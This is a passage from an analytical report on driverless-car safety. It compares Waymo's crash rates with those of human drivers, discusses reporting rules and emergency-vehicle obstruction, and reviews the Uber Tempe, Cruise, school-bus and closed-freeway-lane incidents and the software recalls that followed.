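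An assessor who scores the breadth of a hazard search could still ask for two independent lists and check their overlap. If the teams had the same task but few hazards in common, the developer should keep looking. High overlap is a weaker reason to stop. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, describes two teams doing hazard and operability studies, which examine how an industrial process could depart from its intended operation. Each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios the other had found. With 100 scenarios on each list and 95 in common, the estimate from the formula would be that almost no scenarios were missing from both lists. But the consultancy also reports that more than 80% of the studies it has audited have a gap because the teams did not analyse operations outside continuous running, such as start-up. Two teams that both skipped start-up could produce nearly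 identical lists that omit the same accidents.

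## What fleet records show and leave out

A hazard that every team missed before release may still show up in the records of cars in service. Most public records of driverless cars are crash reports. In the United States, these reports now cover enough miles to compare one fleet, Waymo's, with human drivers in detail.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, based on the crash reports it must file with the federal government. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes human crash rates from police records for the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that people do not report to the police.

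The counts and intervals below are derived from Waymo's published figures, with the human rate treated as exact. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
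| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%).

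The two comparisons agree closely on injuries overall but use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. They differ partly because Waymo adds unreported injuries and concentrates on the dense streets its cars use, whereas the IIHS area includes Oakland and other nearby places. The estimated reduction in the city is 90% by Waymo's method and about 76% by the IIHS method. Both estimates are large, so the cars do seem to reduce injury crashes, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

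Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries between driverless and human-driven crashes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines crashes from all operators that report to the federal government. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and in 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction.

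It is still unsettled whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make that claim. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, so human drivers would have none one time in three. Over 271.3 million miles, about six would be expected. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but it counts three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. At the human rate, the chance of no fatal crashes over that distance is 1 in 400, and the chance of three or fewer is about 15%.

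### How a good average can hide a hazard

Suppose an unlisted hazard causes one injury crash every 50 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, it would account for five or six of the 183 injury crashes. Without them, the reduction in injury crashes would be 82.7% instead of 82.1%, a difference too small to notice in the total.

A faulty software update could disappear in the same way. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. According to Waymo, its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week earlier in 2026. At that mileage, an update that doubled the injury rate for two weeks before engineers withdrew it would add about five crashes to the total.

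Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. Engineers can use such patterns to decide where to look, but only for types of crash that already have a category.

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which the robotaxi touched nothing. If a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide, for example, the company may have to report the crash but does not count it in the comparison. This keeps the comparison fair, since police records do not list human drivers in that position either. But it also excludes a kind of harm that an unusual driver might cause more often than an ordinary one.

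### Obstruction of emergency responders

Crash counts leave out most cases in which a robotaxi gets in the way of firefighters or an ambulance. A robotaxi often stops where it is when it encounters something it cannot handle. Stopping lowers the risk of a collision, but the stopped car may block the only lane to a burning building.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that San Francisco's emergency responders recorded at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and that the fire department's count later reached 74. Eleven of the 74 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, but such harm would be hard to prove. If a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by three minutes and the patient died, the hospital would record a cardiac arrest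 and the robotaxi company would record a safe stop. Only someone with access to both records, and a reason to compare them, could connect the delay to the death.

Waymo says the crash count covers the danger of cars that stop unexpectedly in the road, because it includes any collision with the stopped car. The count does not include the delay to everyone behind that car.

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to self-driving car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. His letter, quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), described cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this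 a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The letter named no companies or specific incidents, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how often the interference happens.

This hazard was already known by 2026. UL 4600's scope included a building fire with hoses across the road, and San Francisco's reports had been public for at least two years. A company can know about a hazard for a long time without removing it, and a falling crash rate gives it little reason to act quickly.

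### The dispute over net risk

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that a self-driving car should be at least as safe overall as a human driver, but argue that this is not enough. In one of their hypothetical examples, road deaths fall by half, but everyone still harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would leave the cars unchanged in that case.

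The example is an extreme case of risk transfer, in which total harm falls while one group's risk rises. Koopman and Widen cite an ethics report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user face a greater risk than before.

Fleet data can reveal a transfer of risk to a group of road users if the records identify that group. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65, so the higher rate in the IIHS study was probably due to chance. Neither study separates road workers or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so neither would show a transfer of risk to them.

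A favourable total can also conceal what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. If a robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and most of the human-driven cars in the comparison do not, the braking might make it crash less even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Insurance data partly address this concern for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

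Their objection about shared failures is harder to answer with past data. Every car runs the same software, so a bad update or a city-wide power cut can affect hundreds of them at once, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Forecasts that treat crashes as independent events, as most of the intervals above do, don't account for this risk.

Supporters of the net measure reply that the public cares most about how many people are hurt. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety officials. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that regulators should judge the technology by data from millions of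 miles, not by "a single viral video". Waymo estimated earlier in 2026 that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Anyone who wants to stop the service over a hazard with no proven victims has to weigh that hazard against the injuries the fleet is estimated to prevent.

This is a strong argument against withdrawing the fleet, but it gives a company little reason to leave a particular hazard unfixed. If the company can keep its cars away from fire scenes by sending them the locations of emergency calls, it can remove much of the obstruction and retain nearly all of the benefit. The fix would hardly change the net figure, so the figure is of little use in deciding whether to make it.

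Net harm is also harder to calculate than a crash rate per mile, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is far safer than a car with a human driver, and because empty robotaxis add to traffic. A fleet with a low crash rate per mile can therefore prevent fewer injuries than that rate suggests.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has since 2021 required companies to report crashes involving automated driving if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, almost any physical contact counted. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage closer to the level at which human drivers must call the police. This keeps hundreds of minor scrapes out of the reports, but a scrape can be the first sign of an unfamiliar hazard. The order also doesn't cover near misses,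 or cases where a vehicle blocks an ambulance and no crash results.

The current US order has no leading indicators, but the rules may become broader. The regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, includes a planned NHTSA rule on assessing automated driving, with metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

EU Regulation 2022/1426, under which authorities approve fully automated vehicles, already goes further by requiring manufacturers to report safety-relevant "occurrences" in service. These include non-critical ones, such as near misses in which an emergency manoeuvre avoids a collision. Blocking an ambulance could qualify under the broad wording, but a manufacturer might argue that its car had behaved safely. The reports go to the authorities, so the public may learn little from them.

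The UN guidelines that preceded the June 2026 regulation on automated driving systems use the same broad idea of an occurrence and call for manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios. If authorities interpret the regulation's monitoring duty as broadly, it will cover near misses and some hazards that don't lead to a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and to publish its conclusions. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. The Act leaves the details of what companies must report to later regulations, including whether they must report near misses and obstructions. The government does not plan to have the full system in place until the second half of 2027.

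### What outsiders cannot check

Waymo publishes its mileage by city and the identification numbers of its crash reports, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. Other operators release little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to publish it. Teoh and colleagues could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, using the company's own figures. A city considering a different operator cannot assume that operator's cars perform as well as Waymo's.

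Nearly all the published indicators are lagging. Waymo says it tests each new software version against acceptance criteria before release, then uses the crash record to check whether its safety case was sound. Its public data include neither those criteria nor a count of near misses. Outsiders can see that injury crashes are rare, but not whether a safety performance indicator has crossed its threshold or how the company responded. Without near-miss counts, the public cannot test whether Positive Trust Balance works in practice.

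A public database of AI incidents includes near misses, but its figures are hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, which it calculates by dividing incidents from several jurisdictions by miles from California alone.

Even the crash reports have gaps. Companies write the descriptions, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all contained redactions and some were completely blacked out. Jang compared the descriptions with the coded answers on the same forms. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated, the description did not mention the airbag, and a language model given only the description classified the crash as too minor to report to the police. The regulator can investigate a company for incomplete reporting, as it did with Cruise, but only if it already suspects a problem.

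Fleet records also leave out remote assistance. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) described the industry as "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". A remote assistant who helps a car past a fire engine may prevent an obstruction several times a week. To outsiders, the car would seem to handle fire engines well, and they would not know how it might behave if the assistants were busy.

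Fleet observation can measure how often recorded events happen, and it now does so fairly precisely for Waymo's injury crashes. The 74 reports in San Francisco exist because firefighters wrote down something that no crash form covered. A hazard that nobody writes down has a recorded rate of zero however often it occurs, and another 271 million miles of crash reports would not change that.

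## Robotaxi hazards that came to light in service

Investigators' reports and recall filings give the dates and causes of a few robotaxi hazards, whereas crash totals do not show how a company learned of a particular hazard or whether its repair worked. Four documented cases are a pedestrian's death in Tempe in 2018, a 2023 San Francisco crash in which a robotaxi dragged a woman along the road, and two faults in Waymo's cars, which drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Before each hazard came to light, the company had either not identified it, identified it but handled it wrongly, or accepted it, knowingly operating despite the danger.

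### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, ample time to brake.

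Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and at each switch it discarded her earlier positions and had to start predicting her path again. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a built-in delay prevented hard braking for one second. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from triggering hard braking. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

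City drivers are used to people crossing between junctions, so this hazard was unidentified only because the designers had left it out. Uber had accepted the hazard of delayed braking: it knew that its car would not brake hard in some emergencies and relied on the employee to do so, but the employee was looking at a phone.

Uber could have tested that reliance. It had cameras pointing at its test drivers but, according to the NTSB, rarely reviewed the recordings. Some months earlier, it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Measuring each week how long drivers looked away from the road could have shown that the claim of constant supervision was false. Engineers could also have counted how often the software changed its classification of an object it was tracking, which would have exposed the other weakness even on drives without a near miss.

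After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept each object's history when its classification changed, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second employee back in the car. When Uber's engineers ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software started braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact. There is little evidence of how well the changes worked in traffic. Uber resumed testing on a much smaller scale and agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020.

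### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers who reconstructed the crash for Cruise found that the software had wrongly registered a side collision and had lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in view of one camera. Moving out of traffic is often the safest response to a light side impact. Apparently nobody had considered what this manoeuvre would do to a person under the car. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a hazard the company had not identified, and the manoeuvre, intended as a safety measure, caused part of the woman's injury.

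In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such crash would have been about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one, so Cruise was unlikely to discover the hazard through mileage alone.

Minor collisions could have given an earlier warning because they are much more common. After each one, engineers could have compared the side of impact logged by the software with the side shown in the recordings. Repeated mismatches would have cast doubt on the claim that the car can tell when it is safe to move after a collision.

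Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company did not give regulators a clear account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had learned of the second movement from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash, but it had already taken its driverless cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the change was never tested in regular driverless service.

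### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and drivers have to wait until the arm folds back. Waymo had evidently identified this hazard, since its cars stopped or slowed down for school buses, but some of the cars set off again too early.

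Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

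The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's field monitoring detected this, and there was no citation. The company determined only later that it was the first known case of the new behaviour.

On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigators considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

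In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. All affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after finishing the repair.

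This was fast compared with a traditional recall, and field feedback worked much as its supporters hope. The company noticed a rising rate, traced it to a cause and changed the software before a car hit anyone. It is unclear whether the company could have acted sooner. On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company can use that figure to calculate the share of encounters in which a car illegally drives past, and track that share as a safety performance indicator.

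Suppose 2,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus per school day, and the safety case allows one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters. The fleet should then make about one illegal pass a week. A software release that makes passes ten times as common would raise that to about ten. An alarm set at four passes in a week would go off in only about 2% of weeks at the allowed rate, but would probably go off within three days of the faulty release. Waymo was evidently tracking something similar, but the committee did not decide until about six weeks after the broad rollout.

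The hazard was therefore identified but handled wrongly. However, apparently no one foresaw how the new predictions would affect an old feature. A hazard list can easily miss this kind of failure, even one that includes both "stopped school bus" and "blocking a priority vehicle", each with a sensible response.

### School-bus incidents after the fix

The Austin school district kept its own count using cameras on its buses. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the cars in these five cases may still have had the old software, and the cases do not prove that the repair had failed.

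Later incidents are stronger evidence. By 23 January 2026 the district had documented 23 passes, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the passes had continued after the December recall. There were only about four new cases in roughly two months, a period that included the winter holiday. The pace had probably slowed, but the numbers are too small to measure the change.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty Waymo car that passed a school bus loading children in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the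 Waymo car moved again.

This illegal pass had a different immediate cause from those in the recall. The car had stopped and remained stopped, but a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Repairing the software's priorities could not have prevented that error, though a count of illegal passes would still have included this one. Waymo could also have had a second person review a sample of the assistants' answers about school buses.

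Austin's school district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, but the attempt didn't work, according to the headline of a Wired article of 29 March 2026 cited by Koopman. Koopman speculates that the growing use of end-to-end machine learning is to blame. In such a system, one large model learns to drive directly from sensor data, and engineers may struggle to work out which new examples will remove an unwanted behaviour. Waymo's explanation of the original defect suggests another difficulty. A car that recognises a school bus but calculates that it is in the way will not improve just from seeing more pictures of school buses.

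Education Week reports that the school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service as the Texas authorities had asked. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By continuing to run its cars at school times after further incidents were reported, Waymo in effect accepted the remaining risk, at least for the time being. Pausing rides for an hour or two on school days would have removed much of that risk with fairly little loss of service.

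### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025.

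Illegal passes clearly continued after the repair, but the word "majority" does not show whether they became more or less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and the fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time. Nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. If the growing fleet averaged three million miles a week over that year, and ten of the weeks fell in the summer holidays, it drove about 120 million miles in school weeks.

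| Invented counts | Rate before the fix | Rate after the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 incidents before, 15 after | 0.56 per million miles | 0.13 per million miles | 78% lower |
| 10 incidents before, 90 after | 0.56 per million miles | 0.75 per million miles | 35% higher |

In both rows, most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the fix looks fairly effective in the first row and useless in the second. NHTSA has the figures that would show how well the fix worked, but it keeps the total confidential. Miles driven are also a poor substitute for the number of encounters with stopped buses, which NHTSA had asked Waymo to count.

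Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and part of the period fell in the summer holidays. The first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. If the cars have improved since March, the cause may be a later change rather than the one Waymo declared complete in November 2025.

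### Entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks in spring 2026, although roadworks are as foreseeable as school buses. They did so again in the autumn, after three rounds of corrections.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a Waymo car that drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing all six events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. Waymo may have been investigating the first event before then, but the report mentions no restriction between 11 and 19 April.

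Because the construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance, the company could have compared its cars' upcoming routes with the road authority's list of closures each night and counted the conflicts. A rising count would have revealed an out-of-date map before any car came near a road worker.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, so better information about closures may not have been enough to prevent this. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided on a recall.

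When Waymo filed the recall on 17 June, the report to NHTSA listed the remedy as still to come. By the amended report of 2 July, all the cars had new software that recognises construction zones, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car inside them. Waymo had also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first of them received the update.

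The November filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three of its cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, another robotaxi drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

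The California DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for manually directed traffic on 6 November but was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

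The two recall filings list 24 entries, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. There may have been more, since Waymo also refers to "other events" when explaining its decision in May. The Machine Record, an incident register, summarises a DMV account of three entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These probably overlap with the 11, so adding them would risk double-counting.

The entries into closed lanes came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. When one car mishandles a closure, every car that follows can make the same mistake, so the 13 entries in spring may have involved as few as three closures. Calculations that treat incidents as independent are therefore unreliable for this hazard. A simple safeguard would have been to block the stretch of road for the whole fleet as soon as the first car drove into a closed lane, which might have kept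 most of the others out.

Waymo had designed its cars to deal with roadworks, so this too was an identified hazard that it handled wrongly. Unlike with the school buses, it did not accept the remaining risk for long after reviewing the incidents. It took its cars off the freeways, at least partly, in April, May and November, though in November only after California had acted.

### Conflicts between sensible rules

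In all four cases, the danger came at least partly from a rule that made sense in other situations. Uber's software delayed braking to avoid false alarms, and Cruise's software moved the car out of traffic after a collision. Waymo's software made way for a bus in one case and tried to avoid other freeway hazards in the second. Checking the response to each hazard separately might not have exposed any of these problems.

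A developer can search for such conflicts before release. If the car has 50 rules for responding to hazards, there are 1,225 possible pairs, and a team that reviews 25 pairs a day can finish in about ten weeks. For each pair, the team would ask what happens when both rules apply and which should take priority. The team would have to repeat part of the work after a software update, because Waymo's conflict over school buses appeared only when new predictions activated an old rule at the wrong time. The search would also miss conflicts among three or more rules, and rules that a machine-learning system has learned but nobody has written down.

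### Whether software recalls work

Press reports give two figures for the number of vehicles in Waymo's closed-lane recall. The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver, and the November recall covered 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation cars. The Machine Record notes that one report attached the June figure to the November recalls. The similar figure of 3,791 comes from a separate recall about flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

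| Filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Position by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | More incidents after the repair, federal query open |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | Interim remedy in all cars when Waymo filed |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 more entries from 1 October |
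| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, final remedy unfinished |
| 19 November 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Update complete before Waymo filed |

The main difficulty in an ordinary recall is getting owners to bring their cars to a garage. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update all of them within two weeks, so the share of cars repaired soon reaches 100%. That figure measures how many cars received the new software, not whether it behaves better, and the filings give no test results that would let an outsider judge.

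The closed-lane case shows roughly how long a proper check might take. Suppose the fleet passes 500 active closures a night, and the company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs 30,000 passes without an entry, which takes 60 nights. Waymo could have used simulation and test drivers before it sent driverless cars back onto the freeways in June, but it cannot have had 60 nights of driverless experience with the new software. The November filing lists no entries between late June and the end of September, so even three months without a listed entry did not show that the problem had gone.

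Both repairs with a published record of later incidents were incomplete. Repairs that work don't make the news, so these two cases are poor evidence about software recalls in general, but they are good evidence that a company should not mark a hazard as closed on the day it finishes an update. Restrictions are more reliable than repairs, since a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, but they last only as long as the company or a regulator is willing to lose the service.

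### Hazards that companies catch quietly

Case reports help show how feedback works because they contain dates, causes and decisions that the crash statistics leave out, but they cannot show how often it works. Waymo's monitoring caught the school-bus event of 22 September 2025 without a citation or a collision, and outsiders know of it only because the problem later led to a recall. If engineers had corrected the software that week, the event might never have been documented publicly.

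Suppose one company finds 200 new hazards in a year and corrects 190 of them before anyone outside notices, while another finds 20 and corrects 10. The first corrects 95% of its hazards before they become public and the second only half, but a reader of recall filings could not tell the two companies apart because each has ten cases on the public record.

Hazards that people outside the company can see are also more likely to become public. Austin's buses carry cameras, and workers and police are present in freeway construction zones, but a robotaxi that frightens an elderly pedestrian into stepping back from a crossing leaves no such record. Companies write their own recall filings and choose which events to describe, though they face penalties for misleading the regulator.

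In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each school-bus incident. If regulators asked all operators the same question about every new hazard, and published the totals without the commercial details, outsiders could compare how many hazards each company had found through its own monitoring with how many it had heard about from a school district, the police or the press.
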